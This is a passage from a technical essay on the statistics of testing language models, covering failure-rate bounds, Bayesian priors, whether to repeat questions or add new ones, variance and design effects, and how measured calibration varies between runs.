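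All these bounds assume the queries are independent. Ku and Siddiqui warn that a company's servers may store and reuse earlier work, route requests differently or change between runs. If a server returned the same stored answer 157 times, the evaluator would learn no more than from one query.

### What a Bayesian bound adds and assumes

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution for p before the test, and updates it with the results. The prior is often a beta distribution, whose parameters, a and b, work like counts of earlier failures and successes. After n queries with no failures, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a, b + n). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate as equally likely and gives an upper bound of about 3 ÷ (n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three.

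Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that p is below this bound. With the exact bound, we know only that the method is wrong at most 5% of the time over many tests. But the uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the model fails more than half the time, which few people would believe about a model they were considering for release.

Priors meant to express ignorance can also give different bounds when there are no failures. After 157 queries without a failure, the one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is 1.9% with the uniform prior and 1.2% with Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice. Winkler and colleagues show that after 20 trials without a failure, priors of this kind can give a bound anywhere from almost zero to 13.3%.

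They recommend using a prior based on real information instead. They assume that the new contrast agent's expected risk equals the old one's, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 clean cases, the upper bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. Most of that improvement comes from the prior, so the bound is only as good as the reasons for thinking the two agents are similar.

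The obvious source of a prior for a language model is an earlier version of it. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don't Pass@k*, tested this by ranking eight simulated models after an update. Results from the old versions improved the ranking when there were few new trials. Giving the old results the weight of 16 trials per question made the ranking worse once more new data had arrived.

A Bayesian calculation also gives a whole distribution for the failure rate, which matters if the rate is used in another calculation. Smith, who co-wrote the contrast agent paper, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. About 13,000 earlier babies had correctly tested negative. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3% using the average of the Bayesian distribution.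 The high estimate of the false-positive rate made the disorder look less likely than it was, even though it had seemed cautious.

The distribution can also predict future failures. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next m queries are clean after n clean ones is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1), so after 157 clean queries there is a 50% chance that the next 157 will be clean. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues argue in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) that evaluators should report this kind of prediction as a range, calculated from a set of plausible priors. For the 157 queries, the two priors above give a range of 50% to 71%. The method assumes that each task starts in a new session and that the test tasks have the same mix as real use.

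### Ruling out a rate and measuring it

About 300,000 clean queries are enough to put a 95% upper bound of one in 100,000 on the failure rate. Measuring a rate of that size is much more expensive. The standard error of an observed rate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), so for rare failures

n ≈ p ÷ (standard error)²

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about 10 million queries. On average, those queries would include 100 failures. In general, a standard error of a tenth of the rate takes about 100 ÷ p queries, and a standard error of a third of the rate takes about 9 ÷ p. Ruling the rate out takes about 3 ÷ p.

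A model whose failure rate is below the required limit can still fail a test that allows no errors. Kim and colleagues estimated how often two models failed on variants of a school maths problem, counting a failure when the most common of 16 answers was wrong. They needed fewer queries because they concentrated on inputs that were likely to fail. The rate was 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, at its low reasoning setting, and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Both rates are below one in a thousand, but if an evaluator required 2,995 queries without a failure to show this, the first model would pass only 47% of the time and the second 16%.

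A larger test that allows a few failures rejects fewer good models. An upper bound of 0.1% requires no failures in 2,995 queries, at most one in about 4,740, or at most three in about 7,750. The first model would pass the largest test 86% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the test in advance, because adding queries until the result is good enough makes a bad model more likely to pass.

The decision to pass a model should take into account the upper bound on its failure rate as well as the observed rate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives an invented example in which the limit for serious failures is 2.5% per conversation. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but its upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support accepting the model. The true rate may still be within the limit, and more data could bring the bound down.

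### Testing one question's confidence

An evaluator can use the same probabilities to test whether a model is overconfident on a single question. Suppose the model always states 99% confidence on that question, and the evaluator wants to know whether its true success rate is only 90%. The evaluator repeats the question and flags the model as overconfident if it makes too many errors.

| Repeats | Errors that trigger the alarm | False alarms (true rate 99%) | Power (true rate 90%) |
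|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 or more | 9.6% | 65% |
| 10 | 2 or more | 0.4% | 26% |
| 30 | 1 or more | 26% | 96% |
| 30 | 2 or more | 3.6% | 82% |
| 30 | 3 or more | 0.3% | 59% |

Thirty repeats with an alarm at two errors is a reasonable compromise. Ten repeats are too few, because an alarm at one error goes off too often and an alarm at two errors misses most overconfident cases.

The number of repeats needed depends heavily on the two rates being compared. Distinguishing a stated confidence of 99.9% from a true accuracy of 99% takes about 300 repeats for similar results, again with an alarm at two errors. Distinguishing 95% from 90% takes well over 100, because even a calibrated model makes many errors at 95%. Severe failures are much easier to confirm, so when one is persistent, the hard part is finding an affected question. The hypothetical model from the first section states 95% on its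 affected questions and is right 5% of the time. Three repeats with an alarm at two errors detect this failure 99% of the time and raise a false alarm on a calibrated model 0.7% of the time.

An alarm shows that the model's confidence is too high for that question, which is a fault in capability calibration. The model could still be calibrated on average over all the questions on which it states 99%, if it is underconfident on others. An evaluator who tests many questions should also expect false alarms. If 200 questions all had a true success rate of 99%, the 30-repeat test would flag about seven of them. Retesting the flagged questions with 30 new repeats each would reduce that to about 0.3 on average, but a question with a true rate of 90% would trigger both alarms only 67% of the time.

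### Can testing establish extreme reliability?

Engineers faced the same problem in the early 1990s, as computers took over safety-critical work in aircraft and nuclear plants. Some aircraft systems had to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If one copy were tested, the first failure would take 1.14 million years to appear on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

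Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. If an observer starts with no relevant knowledge and a program then runs for time t₀ without failing, the chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Without a strong prior, an observer who has seen a system run for some time without failure can give it an even chance of lasting as long again. Even odds of a billion more hours would therefore require a billion hours of observation without a failure. A strong prior would reduce the testing needed, but someone who wanted an expected life of a million hours and could test for only a thousand would essentially have to believe in the million hours before testing began.

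Littlewood and Strigini also examined other sources of that belief and found them too weak. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or 92%, which is far from the near-certainty required. Engineers can combine several separately written programs so that one corrects another's errors, but inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the others, so the programs fail together more often than chance would suggest. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the common ones appear first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

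One reply is that the argument applies only to the most extreme requirements. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Butler and Finelli themselves allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would reveal the first failure in 16 days on average, instead of over a million years. They considered such systems too unusual to help with aircraft control.

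Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, wrote that they had never proposed a fixed limit on how low a failure probability testing can demonstrate, although others had credited them with one, often one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, and faster computers had already moved it. They added that as more testing becomes feasible, the main doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers are trustworthy. They also gave more weight to evidence that a system has no faults. For a simple program, a claim of no faults may be easier to support than a claim of a particular tiny failure rate, but it is little help with a language model already known to make mistakes.

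Low failure rates are easier to bound by testing for language models than for aircraft controls, because an evaluator can run many queries in parallel without waiting for users to ask them. Bounding the failure rate at one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 queries with no failures, which may be affordable if the questions are short. Bounding it at one in a billion would take about three billion.

At these sample sizes, grading errors become a serious limitation. If the grader accepts half of all wrong answers, 300,000 queries with no detected failures support an upper bound no tighter than two in 100,000. If it rejects one correct answer in 10,000, even a perfect model would appear to fail about 30 times, and someone would have to check each case. The evidence also applies only to the version of the model tested. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the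 one it removes, so a program needs another long run without failure after each change.

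## Whether to repeat questions or add new ones

An evaluator who can run 100 queries could ask 100 questions once each, or one question 100 times. Suppose two models fail on 1% of queries. One has only occasional failures, with a 1% chance of failing on each question. The other has only persistent failures, meaning it always fails on 1% of questions and never fails on the rest.

If the evaluator asks 100 different questions once each, the chance of missing the failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, for both models. If the evaluator instead picks one question at random and asks it 100 times, the chance is still 37% for the model with occasional failures, but it rises to 99% for the model with persistent failures, because the question is probably one that the model always gets right.

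### Why new questions never do worse

The same is true of any mix of failures. Let p be the failure probability of a question drawn at random, and let E be the average over all questions. If the evaluator asks one randomly drawn question R times, all R attempts succeed with probability E[(1 − p)^R]. If the evaluator instead asks R different questions once each, that probability is (E[1 − p])^R.

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function (one that curves upwards) is at least as large as the function of the average. The function x^R is convex for x between 0 and 1 when R is at least 1, so

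E[(1 − p)^R] ≥ (E[1 − p])^R

If we raise both sides to the power N, the left side becomes the chance of missing the failure when we ask N questions R times each, and the right side becomes the chance of missing it when we ask N × R different questions. The two sides are equal only if R is 1 or every question has the same failure probability. With two queries to the model with persistent failures, the chance of missing the failure is 99% if we ask one question twice and 98.01% if we ask two different questions.

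The argument also covers designs between the extremes. If S is larger than R, applying the inequality with exponent S ÷ R shows that S repeats per question never do better than R repeats at the same total number of queries. The proof assumes that every query takes the same resources, that the evaluator draws questions independently, and that one failure is enough to recognise the problem.

### Failures that vary between questions

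Real failure probabilities usually fall between these two patterns. A common way to describe them is the beta-binomial model, in which each question's failure probability comes from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. The average failure rate is a ÷ (a + b), and a smaller a + b means that failures are more concentrated in a few questions. The chance that R repeats of one question show no failure is

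b ÷ (a + b) × (b + 1) ÷ (a + b + 1) × … × (b + R − 1) ÷ (a + b + R − 1)

Each factor is larger than the one before, because every success makes it more likely that the question is an easy one.

With a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the average failure rate is again 1%. About two-thirds of questions fail less than once in 1,000 queries, and about 2.4% fail more than one time in ten. The table gives the chance of seeing no failures in 300 queries.

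| Questions × repeats | 1% on every question | Beta, a = 0.1, b = 9.9 | Always fails on 1% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 × 3 | 5% | 6% | 37% |
| 30 × 10 | 5% | 11% | 74% |
| 3 × 100 | 5% | 48% | 97% |

Repeating each question a few times does little harm in the middle column and much more in the last one, so it matters which column real models resemble. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website that tests submitted programs automatically. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 86.7% of its runs with the more detailed of two prompts. It passed all five runs on 75.8% of the problems, compared with the 49% (0.867⁵) expected if every problem had been equally hard for it. Averaged over the 16 models, 79.7% of problems had five passes or five failures.

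Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern in more than 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models. On most tests, the success rates of individual questions roughly followed a beta distribution whose two parameters add up to 1. For a model with a 1% failure rate, that would mean a = 0.01 and b = 0.99, which is far more concentrated than the example in the table. The chance of missing the failure would then be 41% with 30 questions asked ten times, and 86% with three questions asked 100 times. This extends Wang's pattern to very low failure rates, where it may not hold. (A later section describes similarly concentrated failures in arithmetic problems.)

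A fitted beta distribution is a rough planning tool. Zhou and colleagues fitted one to half of their problems and used it to predict the share of the other half that a model would pass five times out of five. The predictions were off by 7.9 percentage points on average. Assuming the same share as in the first half gave an error of 7.7 points. Most of the error came from having only about 50 problems in each half, which is a reason to distrust precise figures from small pilots.

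### Telling a fault from ordinary errors

In the cases so far, one failure has been enough to reveal the problem. It isn't enough for the hypothetical model from the first section, because a single wrong answer at 95% confidence has only a 16% chance of coming from an affected question.

Repeating questions solves this problem because the model's results on ordinary and affected questions are very different. The chance that it gets an ordinary question wrong three times in a row is 0.05³, or one in 8,000, compared with 0.95³, or 86%, for an affected question. A question that the model gets wrong all three times has a 99% chance of being affected.

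Suppose the evaluator asks 350 questions three times each and raises an alarm if the model gets any of them wrong all three times. The chance that a randomly drawn question triggers the alarm is

0.99 × 0.05³ + 0.01 × 0.95³ = 0.0087

so the chance that at least one of the 350 does is 1 − (1 − 0.0087)³⁵⁰, or 95%. If the failure probability were 5% on every question, as the model's confidence implies, the chance of a false alarm would be 1 − (1 − 0.05³)³⁵⁰, or 4%. The whole test takes 1,050 queries. A test of average accuracy with similar power and a similar false-alarm rate takes about 7,000, each on a new question.

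Three is the smallest number of repeats that works here. The table shows what is needed to detect the fault 95% of the time when the alarm goes off only when every repeat of a question is wrong.

| Repeats | Questions | Queries | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 259 | 518 | 48% |
| 3 | 343 | 1,029 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 367 | 1,468 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 386 | 1,930 | 0.01% |

The test also works on the version of the model with an ECE of zero, whose fault no test of the average can detect. Asking 350 questions three times each still detects the fault 95% of the time, because the alarm depends on the results on individual questions. An evaluator can use even fewer queries by repeating only the questions that the model gets wrong the first time, as a later section explains.

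The right number of repeats depends on the model's stated confidence. At 99%, two repeats would keep the false-alarm rate for 350 questions below 4%. At 80%, three wrong answers in a row would be common by chance, so the evaluator would need six repeats. The severity of the failure also matters, because three repeats would detect the fault in only 38% of tests if the model got the affected questions wrong half the time.

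A model can trigger the alarm even if it is calibrated on average. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on every question, always answers the same 95% of questions correctly, and always gets the other 5% wrong. It has perfect response calibration, yet it would trigger the alarm on about one question in twenty. The 4% false-alarm rate applies only to a model with capability calibration, meaning that its confidence is right for each question separately. Real models tend to pass or fail the same questions repeatedly, so many that look calibrated on average would fail this test. The alarm still identifies a question on which 95% is badly wrong, which is what someone looking for rare overconfident failures wants to know. But the evaluator should check the reference answer before attributing the failure to the model, because an incorrect reference answer also makes every repeat look wrong.

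### How much repeats improve an average

When the goal is to estimate an average score, there is a standard formula for what repeats contribute. The variance of the average over N questions with R repeats each is

variance = (between-question variance ÷ N) + (within-question variance ÷ (N × R))

Between-question variance measures how much the questions' true success rates differ. Within-question variance comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and equals the average of p(1 − p), where p is a question's true success rate. Both add to the variance of the estimated average success rate. More repeats reduce only the within-question contribution, while more questions reduce both.

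Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which questions' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, and asking it four times halves it. Even unlimited repeats would reduce it by only two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions, with each asked once, would halve the variance.

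The intraclass correlation is the between-question variance divided by the total of the two. It determines the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is than it would be if every query were on a new question:

design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × intraclass correlation

In the beta-binomial model, the intraclass correlation is 1 ÷ (a + b + 1), or 0.09 for the example with a = 0.1 and b = 9.9. Asking 30 questions ten times each estimates the example model's average failure rate about as precisely as 165 independent queries would. If the failures were all persistent, the correlation would be 1 and the 300 queries would be only as precise as 30 independent ones. The made-up model with 95% confidence has an intraclass correlation of 0.14, so the 1,050 queries in the three-repeat test estimate its average accuracy about as precisely as 815 independent queries would. That loss of precision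 is small compared with the benefit of being able to identify the affected questions.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the intraclass correlation for models that use tools such as web search, mostly with 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on an easier one. On FRAMES, where a model has to combine information from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. For someone looking for failures, a high correlation mainly means that repeats add little. The researchers, who work for You.com, a company that sells search tools for AI systems, treat it as a sign of reliability because the model behaves consistently. But a model that always fails the same questions is also consistent.

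They also give an example with 400 queries in which the between-question variance is five times the within-question variance. Asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than asking ten questions 40 times each. By the same formula, asking 400 questions once each would nearly halve the standard error of the 100-question design.

Zhou and colleagues calculated the most that repeats could achieve on their programming problems. Compared with one run, unlimited runs reduce the variance by a factor of at most

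1 + (within-question variance ÷ between-question variance)

The median variance ratio over 14 models was 1.34. The summary figures exclude two models whose settings were inconsistent with the rest. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. The largest possible reduction for any model was 23%.

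These figures come from one set of problems at a temperature of 0.3, which keeps answers fairly consistent. A higher temperature, or a test with more problems of medium difficulty, would probably increase the within-question variance and make repeats more useful. The judge can also give different verdicts on identical code because of its time limit, so some of the apparent variation in the model comes from the judge.

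A pilot with two or three runs per question is enough for a rough estimate of both variances. The observed success rates of the questions vary more than the true ones, because each rests on only a few runs, so the evaluator has to subtract the part that comes from the runs:

between-question variance ≈ variance of observed rates − (within-question variance ÷ R)

The within-question variance is the average, across questions, of R ÷ (R − 1) × observed rate × (1 − observed rate), where R is the number of answers per question. Wang shows that corrections like the factor R ÷ (R − 1) are essential when comparing two similar models. On a 500-question mathematics test with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of the between-question variance was off by about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce the error.

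Zhou and colleagues used two runs on half of the problems to estimate the intraclass correlation in the other half, with an average error of 0.10 to 0.11. With all five runs the error was still 0.08, because the two halves contained different problems. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend many more runs, 8 to 16 for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning, because they want a stable, precise estimate of the correlation. A rough estimate is enough to decide whether to spend the remaining budget on repeats or on new questions.

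### Counting repeats as if they were new questions

The most common mistake with repeated runs is to pool them, for example by asking 99 questions five times and using 495 as the sample size in the usual formula for the margin of error. Miller explains that this is wrong because answers to the same question are not independent. Mustahsan and colleagues give a formula that pools all the runs, although they later warn against doing so in the same paper.

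The size of the mistake depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In the LeetCode study, GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, with a pooled 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The interval should have been 18.2 points wide for estimating performance on new problems of the same kind, but only 4.1 points wide for estimating performance on more runs of the same 99 problems. When Zhou and colleagues used the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to separate.

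Running the whole test several times and reporting how much the score varies has a similar weakness. It measures only the variation within questions, so it leaves out the chance that a different set of questions would have given a different result. Wang adds that it also measures the variation within questions inefficiently. In a simulated test of 100 questions with five runs, calculating the variance within each question and then averaging gave an estimate whose variance was 500 times smaller.

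New questions can add little information if they are closely related to existing ones. Miller calculated clustered standard errors, which allow for related results within a group of questions, for three tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, so its questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. MGSM has 2,500 questions, which are 250 mathematics problems in several languages, and its ratio was 1.88. The ratio was only 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test, so an evaluator has to measure the effect to know its size.

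The same applies to paraphrases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calculates its margins of error by resampling questions together with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. A thousand paraphrases of 50 questions may reveal failures that depend on wording, but they cover only 50 subjects on which the model might be wrong.

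Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem either. In Miller's example with evenly spread success rates, suppose that each question is true or false and the model always gives its more likely answer at temperature zero. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and repeating questions can no longer reduce any of it. Wang found the same shift in real data from CRUXEval, a test of code understanding. Most of the variance was within questions at a temperature of 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, while the total was similar.

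### Comparing two models on the same questions

Repeats are much more useful for comparing models than for measuring one. If two models answer the same questions, the evaluator can take the difference between their results on each question. This cancels out the difficulty that both models share, which removes much of the between-question variance. The within-question variance remains because each model's random variation is independent of the other's. Wang found that within-question variance was usually the larger of the two in such comparisons.

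HumanEval, a test of 164 programming questions, shows the effect. For two models that each get about half the questions right, this is the difference in score that would be statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Method | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Separate averages, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Separate averages, many answers per question | 8 points |
| Same-question differences, one answer per question | 8 points |
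| Same-question differences, many answers per question | 2–4 points |

The gain can be even larger for two versions of one model. Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to compare two training runs that began from the same point. The between-question standard error of the difference was about a sixth of the within-question standard error. With a single answer per question, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not quite significant. Averaging the results of five successive versions from each run raised it to 3.5.

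This helps an evaluator learn whether an update has made a model worse, but is less useful for learning whether the model is safe. If the old and new versions fail on the same rare questions, the difference between them is zero no matter how many times the evaluator repeats the questions. Wang's data also cover only whether answers were correct, so the balance between the two kinds of variance could be different for confidence scores.

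### When five or ten responses are too few

Some research seems to recommend collecting many answers per question rather than one. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even 5 to 10 responses per item are often not enough. They studied tasks such as rating how offensive a comment is, where people disagree and no single answer is correct. They fitted a simulator to real ratings, generated one artificial model that matched the human responses and another that differed slightly, and checked how often a statistical test could tell the two models apart.

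Homan and colleagues found that the best split between items and responses per item depended on how they scored the models. When they used mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's mean rating of an item and the mean human rating, adding responses per item worked better than adding items. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 responses per item to get a significant result. When they instead counted the items on which one model was closer to the human average, having more items with fewer responses each worked better.

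*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 responses on categorical ratings. For every dataset, at least one measure gave reliable results with 1,000 responses or fewer in total, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten responses per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend adding items to check whether a model agrees with the majority of people, and adding raters to capture the full range of opinion.

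These results are consistent with the variance formula, which describes a plain average of right and wrong answers. Random errors on different questions cancel out in such an average, but not when the evaluator measures a gap on each question and then averages the sizes of the gaps. This is also why a calibrated model has an ECE above zero. Capability calibration has the same problem. Suppose a model states 95% and has a 95% chance of success on every question. If the evaluator asks each question three times and compares the observed success rate with 95%, the average gap is 8.6 points. Adding more questions would only make the estimate of that average more precise, while asking each question 30 times would reduce it to 3.3 points.

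The three-repeat test avoids this difficulty because it only flags questions whose results would be very unlikely if the stated confidence were right, which doesn't require measuring each question's success rate.

### What questions and answers cost

The proof that new questions are never worse assumes that a new question costs no more than a repeat. In practice, someone has to write the question, establish the correct answer and check both, while another repeat may cost a fraction of a cent. If a question costs c_q to prepare and each answer costs c_a to generate and grade, the total cost is N × (c_q + R × c_a). Zhou and colleagues show that the most precise average for a given cost comes from

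R = √((within-question variance ÷ between-question variance) × (c_q ÷ c_a))

On their programming problems, repeating questions is worthwhile when adding a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of generating one answer, and five runs per problem is best when it takes about 88 times. The exact number of runs is not critical. If adding a problem actually took 880 times the resources, using five runs instead of the ideal 16 would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

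For detecting rare failures, the best number of repeats depends much more on how concentrated the failures are. The table gives the total cost, in answers, of a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, assuming that a new question costs as much as 20 answers and that the average failure rate is 1%.

| Repeats per question | Beta, a = 0.1, b = 9.9 | Beta, a = 0.01, b = 0.99 | Always fails on 1% of questions |
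|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,279 | 6,279 | 6,279 |
| 3 | 2,507 | 3,749 | 6,877 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 3,090 | 8,970 |
| 30 | 1,050 | 3,750 | 14,950 |
| 100 | 1,560 | 6,960 | 35,880 |

An evaluator seldom knows in advance which column applies. Three repeats are a safe choice because they save a lot if failures are spread out and add only about 10% to the cost if all failures are persistent. Ten repeats save more in the first two columns but cost over 40% more than single queries in the last column.

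Expensive questions also strengthen the case for using the three-repeat test on the made-up model. At the same prices, that test costs as much as about 8,000 answers, while the test of average accuracy costs as much as almost 150,000 because it needs about 7,000 new questions.

If an expert has to read every answer to grade it, a repeat may take nearly as much work as a new question, and the evaluator should instead ask more questions, once each. Short answers are an exception, because the expert can grade "42" once and apply that grade to every repeat that gives the same answer.

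Once an evaluator has asked every question in a test, repeating them is the only way to learn more from it. The hardest level of GAIA, for example, has only 26 questions in the set that Mustahsan and colleagues used. The same is true when the evaluator only cares about a fixed set of questions. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. If a company wants to know how often its model gives a wrong answer to any of 50 standard emergency questions, it should ask all 50 and use its remaining runs to repeat them.

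## How measured calibration changes from run to run

An evaluator who runs the same calibration test twice will usually get two different scores. The model may give different answers, or the same answers with different confidence. Rewording the request or drawing new questions can also change the score, but rerunning a fixed test won't reveal those effects.

### Different answers to the same question

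When a model is confident, a changed answer has a large effect on the score. If the model states 95% confidence in an answer, changing that answer from right to wrong raises the Brier score of a 100-question test by 0.009.

Changes on individual questions can also cancel out in the average. Yang and colleagues tested three open models at their recommended temperatures and at about half and a quarter of those values. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, gpt-oss-20b had an average success rate of 65.1% at a temperature of 1.0 and 65.7% at 0.25. But the mean squared difference between a question's success rates at the two temperatures was 0.021, which corresponds to a typical change of 14 points. With 100 answers per question at each temperature, chance would account for at most 0.005 of that. An evaluator who tests at a lower temperature than the deployed model uses could therefore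 measure the average accurately and still misidentify which questions are unreliable.

### A different confidence for the same answer

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) studied how confidence changes with the wording of the answer and the prompt. They tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models, using 1,000 test questions from each of four question sets. For each question, they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 0.7 and used GPT-4o to group answers with the same meaning. They then calculated the standard deviation of confidence within the largest group and averaged it over the questions.

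They also tried ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For this test they always took the most likely token, so that any difference came from the prompt. They compared only prompts that led to answers with the same meaning. They also measured sensitivity, which is roughly how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

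The table shows results in percentage points for five of the methods, averaged over the models. The first number in each cell is for SciQ, a set of science questions, and the second is for PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Source of confidence | Variation over answers with the same meaning | Variation over reworded instructions | Sensitivity to a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 7 |
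| Token probabilities of the answer | 8 / 6 | 6 / 5 | 17 / 20 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | 3 / 6 | 5 / 7 | 18 / 25 |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state after the answer | 8 / 5 | 11 / 8 | 21 / 10 |
| Classifier that reads the internal state after the question only | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |

Among the methods that could take the answer into account, stated confidence varies least from run to run, but it also barely changes when the model gives a different answer. This is a problem when looking for occasional failures. If a model usually answers a question correctly with a stated confidence of 95%, an occasional wrong answer will probably also come with a confidence close to 95%.

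Confidence can vary little between runs on average and still swing widely on a few questions. The standard deviation of a question's confidence across runs can't exceed 50 points, so an average standard deviation of one point could come from 2% of questions on which confidence is 0% in half the runs and 100% in the other half, with no change on the rest.

### A different request

Rewording the instructions has a small effect in the table partly because Xia and colleagues used close paraphrases and excluded prompts that changed the meaning of the answer. Larger changes in how the evaluator asks for confidence can have larger effects.

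In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) compared several prompts on questions about medical images. For open-ended questions, the stated confidence of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had an average ECE of 41.9 points. A prompt that asked for several candidate answers reduced it to 35.6. Most of the other prompts for stated confidence didn't help and often made calibration worse.

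The best way to ask for confidence also depends on the model. Before models answered, Yang and colleagues either asked for their probability of being correct or asked whether they could answer correctly and used the token probability of "Yes". On TriviaQA, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had a Brier score of 0.27 when asked for a probability and 0.17 when asked the yes-or-no question. Qwen3-8B did better when asked for a probability, scoring 0.25 compared with 0.33. These scores compare confidence with the success rate over many answers, as explained below. A change in a model's measured calibration between two reports may come from the prompt, so evaluators need to keep the exact wording fixed when they compare versions.

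### A different sample of questions

Rerunning a test does not capture the variation between questions, as the previous section explained. Two hypothetical models that each answer 100 questions once show how much this can matter for the Brier score.

A model whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and which states the correct rate for every question, has an average Brier score of 0.167. The score's standard deviation is about 0.018 when the evaluator reruns the same questions and about 0.020 when the evaluator draws new questions each time, so most of the variation comes from the model's answers rather than from the choice of questions.

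The other model always states 95% and always answers the same 95% of questions correctly. Rerunning the test on the same questions gives the same score every time. With new questions, the score still has a standard deviation of about 0.020, because the number of questions the model always gets wrong varies from sample to sample. Its score is therefore no more precise than the first model's, although an evaluator who saw no change over ten reruns might think it was very precise.

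### Response and capability calibration

The model that always states 95% has perfect response calibration but lacks capability calibration, since its confidence is slightly too low on questions it always answers correctly and far too high on questions it always gets wrong. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls capability calibration "question-conditioned calibration" and describes it as something developers could train models to achieve.

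Let s be the confidence and μ (mu) the model's true success rate on a question. The two Brier scores are then

response Brier score = average of (s − outcome)²

capability Brier score = average of (s − μ)²

Yang and colleagues prove that

capability Brier score = expected response Brier score − average of μ(1 − μ)

The last term is the variance of correctness, which measures how much the outcome varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. The theorem follows from writing s − outcome as (s − μ) + (μ − outcome) and squaring it, which gives the sum of (s − μ)², (μ − outcome)² and a cross term. The chance deviation, μ − outcome, averages zero, so the cross term also averages zero. The square of the chance deviation averages μ(1 − μ).

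Suppose the model has a true success rate of 70% on a question. The variance of correctness is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the scores depend on the stated confidence as follows.

| Stated confidence | Squared error if right | Squared error if wrong | Expected response score | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.0400 |
| 70% | 0.0900 | 0.4900 | 0.2100 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 | 0.0625 |
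| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.3000 | 0.0900 |

The difference between the last two columns is always 0.21. Unlike the capability score, the response score penalises the model for varied answers even when its confidence is exactly right.

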